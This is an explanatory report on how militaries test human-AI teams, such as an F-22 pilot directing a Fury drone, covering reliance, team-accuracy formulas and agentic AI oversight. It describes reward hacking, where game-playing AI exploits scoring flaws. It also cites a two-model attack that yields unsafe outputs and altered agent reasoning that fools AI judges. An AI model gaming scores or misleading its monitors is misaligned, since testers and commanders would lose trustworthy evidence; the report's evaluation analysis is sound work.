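# Testing and Evaluating Human-AI Teams in Military Systems as Game-Playing AI Advances

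## What is being tested, and where game-playing AI comes in

Test and evaluation (T&E) means collecting data on how a system behaves under stated conditions and judging the results against stated criteria. Armed forces do this before they field equipment, and often afterwards. Human-AI teams are fairly new to T&E. Each consists of one or more people and one or more artificial intelligence (AI) systems that must coordinate to complete a task. The person may be a pilot, an intelligence analyst or a commander, and the AI may fly an aircraft, sort images or propose a plan. Some of the AI that plans and manoeuvres comes from work on games and simulated combat, where a program can practise against an opponent millions of times.

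For example, Stassis (2026) reports in *US Air Force F-22 pilot controls unmanned FQ-44 in flight* that an American F-22 fighter pilot gave high-level directives to a YFQ-44A Fury, an uncrewed jet made by Anduril, during a flight in October 2026. The Fury is a collaborative combat aircraft, a type the US Air Force intends to fly alongside crewed fighters. Its onboard software interpreted the directives and carried them out in real time through a series of manoeuvres and simulated combat tasks.

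Testers could examine this arrangement by testing the aircraft, the pilot, or the two together. To test the aircraft, engineers would send it scripted directives and record whether it carried them out, how quickly, and what it did when the radio link dropped. To test the pilot, they could use a simulator with a scripted wingman and check whether the pilot chose sensible directives while still flying the F-22 properly. To test the pair, they would let the two respond to each other and measure whether they completed the mission, how long the pilot took to notice when the software misinterpreted a directive, and whether the pilot's next directive corrected the misunderstanding.

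Suppose the pilot orders the Fury to search an area to the north, and the software takes a longer route to avoid an enemy radar. The pilot expected a straight run, mistakes the detour for a malfunction and cancels the search. Both the order and the route were sound, so testing the pilot and the aircraft separately would not reveal this failure.

Stassis calls the October flight a demonstration, and *F-22 directs YFQ-44A drone in airborne autonomy test* (Singsit, 2026) effectively does the same. A demonstration shows that something can be done once, but not how often the pair would succeed or with which pilots. The Air Force plans to use the data in later software integration and developmental testing.

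### Developmental and operational testing

The US Department of Defense, which has also used the name Department of War since September 2025, divides its testing into developmental and operational testing. Developmental testing checks and improves a design while engineers are still building the product. According to the Office of the Under Secretary of War for Research and Engineering, this work begins as a concept is refined and continues through manufacture, deployment and sustainment. Developmental testers also judge whether the product is ready for operational testing.

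Operational testing checks whether typical users can do their mission with the product in realistic conditions. Title 10 of the U.S. Code defines it as a field test under realistic combat conditions to determine whether weapons or equipment are effective and suitable for typical military users in combat. Congress also kept operational testing separate from developmental testing. The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, a civilian appointed by the President, may advise on developmental testing but may not be responsible for it.

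The phrase "typical military users" matters a good deal once AI is involved. A squadron pilot fresh from a short course may get quite different performance out of the Fury than a test pilot who has spent months with its engineers and learned how it tends to behave.

The test article is the particular component, system or team that testers are examining. In the statute, it is a piece of equipment, and people are the users it has to suit. If the test article is instead the pilot and the software together, testers are also examining the pilot's training and expectations. Strictly speaking, replacing the pilot or updating the software then creates a different test article.

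### What testers measure in a team

A pair is worth testing as a pair when its members are interdependent, meaning that how well one performs depends on what the other does, knows or expects. In the National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming Methods and Models*, a US scientific advisory committee makes this point, saying that a team's performance can't be broken down into individual performances or added up from them. The committee excludes some arrangements that look like teams. An infantry soldier relies heavily on a rifle, a helmet and a map, but these are tools. Several people who report separately to an officer and receive separate orders are not a team either.

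Interdependence comes in degrees. Hughes and Habli (2026), in *What Types of Human-AI Teams Exist?*, use four categories from the psychology of human teams:

- Pooled: each member contributes without interacting with the others, as when a crewed aircraft and a drone search separate areas.
- Sequential: one member must finish before another can start, as when software marks objects in an image and an analyst then reviews them.
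- Reciprocal: two members go back and forth, as the F-22 pilot and the Fury might.
- Intensive: all the members work on the problem together, as a unit.

(The military examples are illustrations.) Hughes and Habli applied these and other categories to 53 experimental papers and found that the label "human-AI team" covered five distinct types of team. In one study they discuss, a person and an AI checked faces at the door of a restricted building; in another, two people and an AI flew a reconnaissance photography mission. Hughes and Habli doubt that findings from one type apply to another, and their doubt seems well founded. The five types are probably not a full list for defence, because the search covered only papers with the phrase "human-AI team", and much military work uses the terms "human-autonomy" or "human-machine" teaming.

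Situation awareness and workload describe the human side of the pair. Situation awareness is an operator's grasp of what is happening, what it means and what is likely to happen next. The F-22 pilot might see that the Fury has turned and understand why, but not know where it will go in the next minute. Workload is the mental effort that a task demands. Researchers measure it with questionnaires, with physiological signals such as heart rate, or by giving the operator a second task and seeing how much performance on it drops.

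Calibrated reliance means accepting the AI's output when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. Suppose an AI labels 100 radar contacts as hostile or not hostile and gets 90 right. An operator who accepts every label ends with 10 errors. A second operator overrules 15 correct labels and ends with 25 errors. A third overrules 8 of the 10 wrong labels and 2 of the correct ones, and ends with 4 errors. A test of the AI alone would show 90 per cent accuracy in all three cases, so reliance needs its own measure.

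Trust is related to reliance, but it is an attitude, whereas testers can observe reliance. The Department of Defense's *DT&E of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025) includes "calibrated trust" and human-machine teaming among the matters for early testing. The National Academies' *Test and Evaluation Challenges in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems* (2023), the report of a later committee, states that people risk placing too much or too little confidence in such a system until they have experience with it.

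That committee also proposed judging the team's result by whether the people and the AI together do better than the people alone, the AI alone, or the previous version of the combined system. A result that beats both the human alone and the AI alone is called synergy. The third operator in the example beats the AI alone, but to claim synergy a tester would also need to know how that operator does without AI. The committee noted that early AI models often do worse than the system they are supposed to replace.

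### Tools, advisers and acting agents

How closely a person and a machine depend on each other varies with what the machine does. Some automation follows fixed rules. For example, a military satellite enters "safe mode" when its sensors register a particular fault. Engineers specified the trigger and the response in advance, so testers can compare the satellite's behaviour with the specification.

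Other systems advise people, as in Project Maven, a US programme that uses AI to detect and tag objects in imagery and other intelligence so that human analysts can decide where to direct their attention. The Atlantic Council's *How modern militaries are leveraging AI* (2023) counts this as human-machine teaming, although the machine has no physical form. Testers need more than Maven's error rate, because an analyst may ignore a correct tag or accept a wrong one.

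A third group of systems acts, including the Fury, whose software turns a general directive into particular movements without a person approving each one. For weapons, the main distinction is who selects the target. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) sets out the US policy on this. An autonomous weapon system can select and engage targets without further intervention once someone has activated it, while a semi-autonomous one is meant to engage only targets, or groups of targets, that an operator has selected.

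For a system that acts, the tester also has to assess supervisability, which is whether the operator has the understanding, time and means to notice a problem and intervene. According to the National Academies' summary, a NATO working group listed similar conditions for meaningful human control. The person needs freedom of choice, a way to affect what the system does, time to do so, enough understanding of the situation, and the ability to predict how the system will behave. An aircraft with an excellent override switch fails the last condition if its pilot cannot predict its behaviour well enough to know when to press the switch.

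Autonomy and AI are separate properties, although people often use the words interchangeably. In the Department of Defense's terms, a machine has autonomy when someone has delegated a task to it, and AI is one means of carrying out the task. The satellite in safe mode has a great deal of autonomy over one narrow function and may contain no AI. AI doesn't have to learn, since the Department includes software built on complex hand-written rules. A system can also move between groups as operators gain confidence in it and delegate more of the work. A system that only gave advice may then begin to act, sometimes with little change to its code.

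Researchers still disagree about whether "team" is the right word. The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman argues that the metaphor misleads users about what machines can do, and prefers terms such as "supertools" that leave the human plainly in charge. The National Academies committee kept the word. It pointed out that armed forces have long worked with animals, and said that calling a machine a teammate does not give it equal authority or responsibility. The label matters little for testing, because if the pilot's best action depends on what the software will do next, and vice versa, the measurement problem is the same under any name.

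### How a game-playing AI learns

Game-playing AI chooses actions over many steps to reach a goal in a game, wargame or simulated contest. Older programs of this kind mostly searched ahead through possible moves. IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, worked that way. Many later ones use reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by trial and error. In a simulated dogfight the cycle runs as follows:

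1. The program receives the state, a description of the situation: the positions, speeds and headings of both aircraft, say, and the fuel remaining.
2. It selects an action from those available, such as a turn, a climb or a shot.
3. The simulator works out the next state and returns a reward, a number that is positive for a hit and negative for a crash.
4. The cycle repeats until the fight ends. Over many fights the training procedure adjusts the program so that actions which led to more reward become more likely.

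The result is a policy, a rule that links each state to an action or to a set of probabilities over actions. Training aims at the total reward over the whole fight, usually with later rewards counting for less:

R = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

Here r₁ is the next reward, r₂ is the one after it, and γ (gamma) is a discount factor between 0 and 1. A reward that arrives ten steps later counts for about 35% as much as an immediate one if γ is 0.9, and about 90% as much if γ is 0.99. The designers' choice of γ therefore affects how readily the AI gives up a small gain now for a larger one later.

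A learner also needs other players, and in self-play the AI plays many games against, or alongside, copies of itself. Its opponents improve as it does, so it always has one of roughly its own strength and does not need human experts to play against. Designers often keep older copies in the pool so that the AI does not lose the ability to beat them. The drawback for teaming is that the AI trains with partners that share its habits, which a human pilot does not.

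The games that drew military interest are closer to combat than chess is, because chess players see the whole board and take turns. These games have hidden information, time pressure, and an opponent who adapts. They also give a score, so developers can see at once whether a change helped. Well-known examples are *StarCraft II*, the strategy game played by DeepMind's AlphaStar, and the simulated air combat of the AlphaDogfight Trials, a US contest. Armed forces also had their own simulators and wargames in which to use game-playing programs.

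A high score in a simulator mainly shows how well a system performs in that simulator. The National Academies committee made the general point that measurements against training data are valid for operations only if the data represent the conditions of use. If a dogfight program has always been given its opponent's exact position, its scores don't show how well it would perform with a noisy radar.

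The word "gaming" causes some confusion because it has two meanings here. It can mean that a person or an AI plays a game, such as a wargame or a simulated contest. It can also mean that an AI exploits a flaw in the score or the simulator, which researchers also call reward hacking or specification gaming. For example, if the designers award points for every second that an aircraft keeps its nose on the enemy, the AI may learn to trail the enemy until time runs out and never fire. If the simulator permits a turn that would tear the wings off a real jet, the AI may use that turn to win every time. Either AI would get top scores, and a tester who saw only the scores could mistake it for a skilled pilot, so testers need separate checks for this kind of exploitation.

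### The question for testers

A more capable Fury would accept broader directives and decide more of the details itself. Its pilot would intervene less often, but each intervention would require a better guess about what the software was about to do. According to research cited by the National Academies committee, the need for coordination grows as a technology becomes more capable. If that is right, commanders will learn less and less from separate tests of pilot and aircraft about how the two will perform together in combat.

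Does more capable AI make the operator and machine so dependent on each other that testers must evaluate them together? Can testers do so when operators differ, software changes between trials, and the Department of Defense describes its own models and measures of human-autonomy teaming as not yet comprehensive or mature?

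## The argument that more capable AI cannot be tested apart from its operator

The argument for testing an operator and an AI together runs as follows:

1. Commanders need to know how well the two will carry out a mission together.
2. The result depends partly on how each responds to the other.
3. A more capable AI changes those responses, because it takes on different work, makes different mistakes and gives the operator different reasons to rely on it.
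4. Tests of the AI alone, or of the operator with an earlier version, therefore leave commanders unsure how the new pair will perform.

Almost everyone accepts that operators and machines affect each other, but people disagree about how much their behaviour towards each other changes as the machines become more capable, and so how much separate tests miss.

### The National Academies' case

The later of the two National Academies committees applied this argument to game-playing AI in *Emerging AI Technologies and Future T&E Implications* (2023), a chapter of its study for the US Air Force. The chapter reviews programs such as AlphaZero, which learned chess, Go and shogi entirely through self-play, and Pluribus, which plays poker. The committee expected similar methods to become important to the Air Force in command and control, logistics, scheduling and autonomous systems.

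The committee found that these methods would make Air Force systems more capable, but also make the relationship between people and AI "much more interrelated and complex" and therefore harder to test. Many tests would have to examine how people and AI work together. Users already take part in operational tests, but the committee wanted testers to involve them continuously, from early development until the system is in service.

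The committee forecast that teams would become harder to test as their AI improved, but it cited no experiment in which this had happened. The National Academies' *Definitions and Perspectives* (2023) does describe how it could happen. Operators may delegate more as their confidence grows, so the division of workload keeps changing. If the AI is advanced enough, the person and the machine might trade roles depending on which is better at the current task. The machine might also work faster than its operator finds comfortable. The committee found no clear standards for handling any of this in tests.

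Suppose a pilot new to the Fury checks every leg of the route it proposes. Six months later, after dozens of uneventful flights, the same pilot gives it a search area and turns to other work. The software hasn't changed, but test results from the first month no longer reflect how the pilot uses it.

The committee also hoped that AI would adapt to each user's preferences and past behaviour. That might improve how each pilot and AI perform together, but every pilot would then fly with slightly different software, so a test of one pair would be weaker evidence about the others.

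The National Academies' *Evolution of Test and Evaluation in Future AI-Based DAF Systems* (2023) calls for much closer and more continuous work among designers, testers and operators, and sees no clear line between developmental and operational testing for AI. But it still supports separate tests, saying that testers can do much of their work on an AI component before they test it as part of a complete weapon system. One speaker told the report's committee about an AI component whose rapid testing stalled because flight tests of its host system ran late.

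The committee's position is therefore more moderate than the strongest version of the argument. Testing the AI without its operator can find many of the AI's own faults early, but testers may still misjudge its effect on the whole system if they rely on those scores.

### Observability, predictability and directability

Matthew Johnson and Jeffrey Bradshaw, whose work on interdependence the committee cites, have analysed what the members of a team need from each other. They use three requirements, which apply in both directions:

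- Observability: each member can see what the other is doing, and what it knows about the task and the surroundings.
- Predictability: each member behaves regularly enough for the other to plan around it.
- Directability: each member can influence what the other does, and can take direction in turn.

When the F-22 pilot mistook the Fury's detour for a malfunction and cancelled the search, observability was poor because the pilot could not see that the software had detected an enemy radar. Predictability was also poor because the pilot expected a straight run. Directability was excellent because the aircraft obeyed the cancellation at once, but as a result the pair lost a sound search.

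Without a pilot, engineers can confirm that the Fury transmits its planned route and obeys a cancellation, but not that a busy pilot will notice the route on the display or draw the right conclusion from it.

AI can become harder to predict as it becomes more capable. The National Academies committee noted that game-playing programs have developed strategies better than those people worked out over centuries of play. An AI's manoeuvre might likewise be the best one available and still look like a mistake to the pilot. The committee also warned that AI whose decisions exceed human ability can fail in unexpected and possibly catastrophic ways. The pilot may then have only seconds to tell a good but unfamiliar manoeuvre from a dangerous fault.

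### A formula for team accuracy

Simple arithmetic shows how a better AI can produce a worse team. Suppose an AI recommends one of two labels for a radar contact, "hostile" or "not hostile", and an operator either accepts the label or overrides it. Then:

Team accuracy = a·c + (1 − a)·d

Here a is the share of the AI's recommendations that are right, c is the share of right recommendations that the operator accepts, and d is the share of wrong recommendations that the operator overrides. So a·c is the share of contacts that the AI labels correctly and the operator accepts, and (1 − a)·d is the share that the AI labels incorrectly and the operator corrects. Since there are only two labels, overriding a wrong one always gives the right one.

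The following numbers are invented. They describe 1,000 contacts before and after an upgrade to the AI.

| | Before the upgrade | After the upgrade |
|---|---|---|
| AI accuracy (a) | 85% | 90% |
| Right advice accepted (c) | 98% | 98% |
| Wrong advice overridden (d) | 80% | 20% |
| AI errors | 150 | 100 |
| AI errors the operator corrects | 120 | 20 |
| Right labels the operator spoils | 17 | 18 |
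| Team errors | 47 | 98 |
| Team accuracy | 95.3% | 90.2% |

After the upgrade, the AI makes 50 fewer errors but the team makes 51 more. If the operator had still caught 80% of the AI's errors, team accuracy would have risen to 96.2%. The operator has to catch about 71% of the upgraded AI's errors for the team to do as well as before.

A tester who measured only the AI's accuracy would approve the upgrade. A more careful tester might measure the new AI's accuracy and the operator's habits with the old AI, and put both into the formula. The resulting prediction, 96.2%, would still be six points too high, because the operator's habits changed with the upgrade. Only a test of this operator with the new AI would have found the right figure.

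In *Human-centred Test and Evaluation of Military AI*, a record of a conference session in Seoul, Helmer, Boardman and colleagues (2024) similarly suggest that a system whose AI is right 95% of the time may be less reliable than one whose AI is right 90% of the time, if people struggle to make up for the gaps in the 95% system. They give no data for this illustration, but the formula shows that it is possible. Suppose operators accept 98% of right advice in both cases. If they catch 20% of the 95% AI's errors, team accuracy is 94.1%. If they catch 80% of the 90% AI's errors, it is 96.2%.

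Helmer also said that many military systems depend on a person to fix the machine's errors, and that testers generally do not check effectively whether people do so. He added that testers often fail to account for people who overrule the machine when it is correct. In the formula, this amounts to guessing d and setting c to 100%.

The formula treats all errors as equally bad, although labelling an airliner as hostile is usually worse than missing a decoy. It also assumes that an operator who rejects a wrong answer then chooses the right one, which may not happen when there are more than two options. And it can't predict c or d, which testers have to learn by watching people work with the AI.

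### Why operators might catch fewer errors

Human factors researchers, who study how people work with equipment, describe two problems that could lower d. The first, the out-of-the-loop problem, affects people who monitor a system instead of controlling it. According to research summarised in *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026), they take in information more passively, notice failures later and need time to work out what is happening before they can intervene. More automation usually improves routine performance and often reduces workload, but it lowers situation awareness and makes people worse at recovering when the automation fails.

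Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output instead of looking for other evidence or weighing it properly. A related problem is complacency, in which operators pay less attention to a system as it becomes more reliable and are less prepared when it goes wrong. An increase in a can therefore reduce d. The worked example illustrates this mechanism, but its drop from 80% to 20% is probably extreme for a five-point improvement in the AI.

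Better displays help only partly. Richard and colleagues report that making a system more transparent tends to improve situation awareness and performance, though some displays increase the operator's mental workload. Explanations can also lead people to rely too much on a system by making its wrong answers sound more plausible.

Even if the operator stays alert, d may fall because the AI's remaining errors are harder to spot. Suppose 120 of the old AI's 150 errors were obvious and 30 were subtle, and the operator caught all the obvious ones and none of the subtle ones. An upgrade that removes 50 obvious errors leaves 70 obvious and 30 subtle, so d falls from 80% to 70%. Team errors rise from 47 to 48. The team gains nothing from the better AI because the operator was already catching the errors that the engineers fixed.

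An upgrade can also move an AI's errors to cases where the operator doesn't expect them. In *Updates in Human-AI Teams* (2019), Gagan Bansal and colleagues had participants make decisions with advice from an AI and learn from experience when it tended to be wrong. The researchers then updated the AI and found that an update could make the AI more accurate but the team less accurate if the new version made mistakes where people had learned to trust the old one.

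Bansal and colleagues measured an update's compatibility as the share of cases the old version got right that the new version also gets right. For example, suppose the old AI is right on 850 of 1,000 cases and the new one is right on 900, including 800 of the original 850. Compatibility is 800 ÷ 850, or about 94%. The other 50 cases are new errors, and they fall where the operator has learned to stop checking. On three prediction tasks, the researchers found that ordinary training did not produce compatible updates. They proposed a training method that penalises new errors, though it can reduce accuracy somewhat.

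This is direct evidence for the third step of the argument, though it comes from a laboratory task and not from trained military operators. Operators can learn how a new version behaves, so the harm should be greatest soon after an update. Testers can measure compatibility without people by running both versions on the same cases. This would show which updates most need a test with operators, though not how much a particular operator will suffer from an update.

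### Agents that remember and delegate

The formula fits an AI that gives one piece of advice at a time, whereas agentic AI pursues a goal over many steps and chooses how to reach it. An agent may search databases, run other software, store notes and pass tasks to other agents. In June 2026 the Department of Defense launched Agent Network, which will use AI agents to scan intelligence and operational systems continuously and present commanders with options. The Department promised rigorous testing and oversight.

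Richard and colleagues asked how much confidence current test methods can justify in such systems. They organised their answer around the assurance case, which consists of a claim about the system, evidence from tests, and an argument connecting the two. For example, the claim might be that a planning agent keeps its proposals within the rules of engagement, and the evidence might be 500 test runs without a violation. The argument would then give reasons to expect the agent to behave the same way on operations. Richard and colleagues hold that agents weaken this argument. Even if the 500 runs are good evidence of how the agent behaves in tests, they may be poor evidence of how it will behave in the field.

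To reach this view, they collected 240 test practices from 26 public documents, mostly from the United States, Britain and NATO, and identified what each practice assumes about the test article. They found eight assumptions and sorted them into four clusters.

| Cluster | What testers assume | How an agent weakens the assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Specifiability | They can divide the system's behaviour into classes and sample each class | It combines tools and steps in ways that nobody listed in advance |
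| Specifiability | They know what inputs the system will receive | It decides for itself which sources to consult |
| Specifiability | The set of connected tools and platforms stays fixed | It may gain new tools and subagents after certification |
| Stability | Repeated trials are independent samples of one stable process | Each step depends on the previous one, so small early differences can grow |
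| Stability | Evidence remains valid until someone declares a change | Its memory alters its behaviour without any new software version |
| Stability | The objective stays fixed throughout | It reorders its priorities as the situation changes |
| Composability | The behaviour of the parts is a guide to the behaviour of the whole | Agents send each other messages that no designer specified |
| Supervisability | An operator understands the system and has the awareness, authority and time to intervene | It adapts, delegates and acts faster than the operator can follow |

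In one of their scenarios, an agent with memory maintains a picture of the ships and aircraft around a naval task group, and officers take turns supervising it. When one officer relieves another, the agent passes on its own earlier inferences along with what the sensors observed, without distinguishing the two. The new officer may therefore mistake an inference for an observation. The agent's accumulated notes also affect what it does next, although they did not exist when testers examined it. Because nobody has installed new software, no rule requires a new test. The navy could freeze the memory, but officers want the agent because it remembers.

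In another scenario, a planning agent delegates supply, strike and intelligence collection to three subagents. Each returns a sound plan, but the plans make conflicting assumptions about where friendly forces will be and when. A tester who examined each plan separately would find nothing wrong. Staff officers used to notice such conflicts when they talked to one another, but delegating the work to subagents removes those conversations.

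Richard and colleagues also cite an experiment in which an attacker obtained unsafe outputs 43% of the time by using two AI models together, while each model alone complied less than 3% of the time. The experiment involved a deliberate attack and not a military planning system, but it shows that two components can pass their own safety tests and fail in combination. Testing the whole system may not solve the problem. Richard and colleagues report that in seven of ten recent designs for coordinating agents, the claimed effects were smaller than the ordinary variation between runs.

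The evidence for the wider conclusion is indirect, because Richard and colleagues inferred the weaknesses mostly from the properties of agents and written descriptions of test methods. They did not test a military agent, and they acknowledge that classified programmes may have closed some of the gaps.

The review also concerns agents built on large general-purpose models, so its conclusions do not carry over fully to all game-playing AI. For example, a dogfighting program that its developers freeze after training keeps no memories from one flight to the next and delegates nothing to subagents. Testers can therefore assume much more about its stability and composition, though it may still surprise its pilot. Memory, delegation and an open-ended choice of actions weaken most of the eight assumptions, and these features often accompany greater capability but are distinct from it.

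### Why supervisability remained unassessed

Richard and colleagues identified supervisability, the cluster most directly relevant to human-AI teams, but did not assess how testers could establish it. They give two reasons. First, supervisability belongs to the operator and the system together, so the evidence has to come from studies of people, which were outside the test practices they had collected. Second, it depends on stability, because testers can judge whether an operator relies on an agent to the right degree only if they know how reliable the agent is, and the reliability of an agent with a memory may change over time.

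They call this the largest gap in the field. They argue that until testers have criteria for situation awareness, intervention time and supervisory load, a promise of human oversight is based only on an operator's presence, without evidence that the operator exercises any oversight.

A log of approvals is weak evidence of oversight. Richard and colleagues point out that approval rates rise when a system becomes more reliable, and also when approval becomes routine. The worked example makes this concrete. The operator's approval rate is the share of all recommendations that he or she accepts, right or wrong:

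Approval rate = a·c + (1 − a)·(1 − d)

The approval rate is 86.3% before the upgrade and 96.2% afterwards. A much better team could have the same 96.2% approval rate. If its AI is right 98% of the time, and its operator accepts 98% of the right advice and catches 90% of the errors, its accuracy is 97.8%, compared with 90.2% for the upgraded team. A commander who saw only the log could not tell the two teams apart. Richard and colleagues recommend recording rejections and the reasons for them. Testers would also need to know which recommendations were wrong, perhaps by planting some errors themselves.

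### Narrower claims that survive

Richard and colleagues conclude that the public record can't support a broad claim that an agentic system will behave acceptably in command and control. They think that testers could support narrower claims, provided that the methods mature:

- A bounded mission. Testers vouch for the agent only in a stated role and under stated conditions, such as proposing supply routes within one theatre. Developers of self-driving cars do something similar with road types, weather and speeds. Military conditions are harder to state in advance, because an enemy is trying to change them.
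- A correct path as well as a correct answer. Testers show that they can recognise an unsafe or invalid plan even when the final result looks acceptable. For this they need a record of each step and a reliable way to judge it. Some researchers use another AI model as the judge, but Richard and colleagues cite work in which altering an agent's written reasoning, while leaving its actions unchanged, raised the judge's false-positive rate by up to 90%.
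- Enforced limits. Separate software checks the most consequential actions against fixed rules and blocks any violation before it happens. This works for a rule such as "do not assign a unit without authorisation". It works much less well for "carry out the commander's intent", which no one has managed to write as a precise rule.
- Known variation. Testers run the same task many times with the same software, tools and starting memory, and report how much the results differ.

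Some of the evidence would have to be gathered while the system is in service. For example, a force could keep a frozen copy of the agent as it was at certification, run it on a sample of live inputs, and compare its outputs with the fielded agent's to see how far the fielded agent has drifted. Richard and colleagues also want a named owner for whatever uncertainty remains, and approvals that expire under set conditions, so that commanders keep deciding whether to field the system.

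These narrower claims would make the agent better understood, which should help anyone who later tests it with operators. They don't replace that test, because even if the software blocks every unauthorised assignment, the force's protection still depends on how well the officer decides which assignments to authorise.

### Older systems had the same problem

Some specialists doubt that AI calls for a new approach to testing. Helmer told the Seoul session that the goals of testing have not fundamentally changed. In his view, many of the problems already exist in older systems, though AI may make them worse. He also thinks some methods will need to evolve.

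History supports him, since testers had good reason to study people and machines together long before AI could play *StarCraft II*. The National Academies committee noted that poor cockpit design limited performance in the Vietnam War and led to decades of work on fitting aircraft to their crews. It also cited the Boeing 737 Max crashes as a recent example of poor human-system design. The Patriot air-defence batteries that shot down friendly aircraft in 2003 used an older form of automation.

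The committee explained that with older equipment, established test processes and long operational use taught crews how their hardware and software could fail, what the warning signs were, and how to respond. A system that changes every few weeks, or whose behavior changes with what it remembers, gives crews less time to learn this. A second difference, according to Helmer, is that AI usually needs a very large number of test cases, while people can complete only a few. He added that no one can yet simulate human operators in a validated way, so testers can't use simulated people to run the remaining cases.

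Helmer's objection therefore shows that joint testing is not a new need, but the need may still be growing. His colleague Michael Boardman, of Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, argued that testers must treat the user as part of the system, including the user's training and understanding of the machine. He also expected testing to be repeated whenever the context of use changes, possibly at short notice and in the theatre of operations.

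The US Department of Defense gives a practical reason to begin testing early. Its developers tend to design an AI-enabled system together with the plan for how forces will use it. If testers find only at the end that operators cannot work with the system as planned, both the system and the plan may need costly rework.

### Teammate, handler or tool

Ben Shneiderman objects to the word "teammate", and Lieutenant Colonel Adam Hepworth of the Australian Army took a similar position at the Seoul session. He proposed "decision custodianship", in which algorithms are tools that extend what people can do, and people keep responsibility for the decisions. Nancy Cooke, who studies human teams, instead suggested in a briefing to the National Academies committee thinking of AI as "a teammate of a different species" and comparing people's dealings with it to their dealings with pets.

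Wood (2026) argues in *AI, Trust, and Teaming* that in war and medicine, people should at first treat autonomous and opaque systems somewhat as they treat dogs, and should see themselves as "handlers" instead of "users". Handlers have to understand an animal's strengths and limits, and they remain responsible for what happens when they put it to work. Wood thinks people should eventually see such systems as collaborators.

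Wood also separates two kinds of trust, following research by Bertram Malle and Daniel Ullman. Performance trust concerns whether a system is capable and reliable, and moral trust concerns whether it is sincere and ethical. A targeting system might reliably find and hit enemy vehicles without checking whether civilians are nearby. It would pass a reliability test, but an operator who trusted it in general because of that result would be making a serious mistake.

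Neither alternative to "teammate" weakens the case for joint tests. People can rely on a tool too much, as drivers do when they follow satellite navigation down an unsuitable road. If anything, the handler comparison strengthens the case, because good handling depends on knowing how a particular animal is likely to behave.

### Greater autonomy may reduce the dependence

Greater capability could also make operator and machine less dependent on each other, which is a more serious difficulty for the argument. If the Fury could complete a search by itself, its pilot would give one order and wait for the result. The National Academies committee expected some game-playing AI to work completely alone for periods, for example in cyber operations and electronic warfare, where people react too slowly. Its finding that teams will become more interrelated therefore can't apply equally to every system.

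When an AI works alone, evaluators have to rely mostly on tests of the machine. The committee recommended additional fail-safes and data logs for such systems. It also discussed mathematical methods that identify situations that could lead to failure and steer the system away from them. If these methods come with guarantees, testers have fewer situations to cover. The committee noted that the methods are still difficult to apply to large and varied problems.

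The AI's results still depend partly on a person, who decides when to start the system, what limits to set and when to take over. Suppose an AI completes 98 missions out of 100 unaided and hands the other two to its operator. The operator can raise the pair's success rate only from 98% to 100%, so the average can understate the operator's importance. Those two missions are likely to be among the hardest, and the operator comes to them after a long period with little to do, when the out-of-the-loop problem is worst. Richard and colleagues report that the time available to intervene is one of the most consistent predictors of how well people take over, and that it often matters more than experience.

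Rare handovers are also hard to test. With two handovers in every 100 missions, testers would have to run 1,000 ordinary missions to see 20. They could stage handovers instead, but an operator who knows one is coming will watch for it, while an operator on a real mission might not. A realistic test would need long stretches without a failure, followed by one the operator has no reason to expect.

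## How a human-AI team is tested

Staged handovers are one of many things that testers have to plan before the first trial. To see the others, suppose the US Air Force has upgraded the Fury's software and has to decide whether its F-22 squadrons should get the new version. A test of pilot and aircraft together might go through six steps:

1. Testers turn the decision into a question that data can answer. "Is the new software better?" is too vague. "Do squadron pilots complete more searches within 30 minutes, under jamming, with the new version than with the old one?" names the users, the task, the conditions and the comparison.
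2. They fix the test article. They record the software version, the cockpit display, the pilots' training and the rules on who decides what, because a change to any of these halfway through would mix results from two different teams.
3. They choose measures and set a pass mark, such as five more completed searches in every hundred with no increase in airspace violations.
4. They choose the conditions, including missions at the edge of what the software can handle.
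5. They run the trials, usually beginning in simulators. With live, virtual and constructive simulation, they can combine a real F-22 in flight, a second pilot in a simulator and computer-generated enemies in one exercise.
6. They compare the results with the pass mark and advise the Air Force to field the software, restrict it, fix it or collect more data.

It isn't obvious when testers should settle the third step. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) warns that contracts which specify evaluation criteria too early can hinder development, since engineers usually train several models before they find a satisfactory one. *Safe and Effective* (2025), from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, recommends that programme offices keep revising their main measures with testers and operators,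 because good technical scores may not mean good performance on operations. But testers who can move the pass mark after seeing the results can pass almost any system. The sensible compromise is to revise the measures during development and freeze them before the trials used to decide whether to field the system.

The fourth step can easily go wrong, as a medical case described in the National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) shows. An AI that detected a diabetic eye disease was about as accurate as human specialists under controlled conditions but proved unusable in clinics in Thailand. Emma Beede and colleagues found the reasons only when they studied the clinics. A military system could fail in the same way if testers gave operators quiet rooms, clean data and no other tasks.

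### Four comparisons

The team's score means little without a comparison. In this invented example, pilots complete 80% of searches without the Fury, and the Fury completes 90% on its own once someone gives it a search area. Pilots complete 84% with the old software and 87% with the new software.

| Comparison | What it tells the Air Force | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| New team and pilot alone | Whether the AI helps the pilot | +7 points |
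| New team and AI alone | Whether the pilot helps the AI | −3 points |
| New team and the better of the two alone | Whether there is synergy | −3 points |
| New team and old team | Whether to release the upgrade | +3 points |

Written as a formula, synergy is:

Synergy = T − max(H, A)

T is the team's score, H is the human's score alone, and A is the AI's score alone. In the example this is 87 − 90, or −3 points. A contractor's report that the AI improved pilots' results by seven points and a critic's report that pilots made the AI's results worse could both be true.

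The Air Force may have good reason to keep the pilot even when synergy is negative. The law or military policy may require a person to make certain decisions. A pilot whose involvement makes the team fail three more searches in a hundred may also prevent a rare attack on a friendly aircraft, so testers should count serious errors separately from completed missions.

Fair baselines are hard to arrange. Pilots who have flown with the Fury for a year may be out of practice at searching without it, which would lower H and make the AI look more useful than it is. Safety rules may forbid running the AI alone on the range, so testers have to do it in a simulator, and then A and T come from different settings. For many systems, the human-alone result also shows what the force could still do if an enemy jammed the link.

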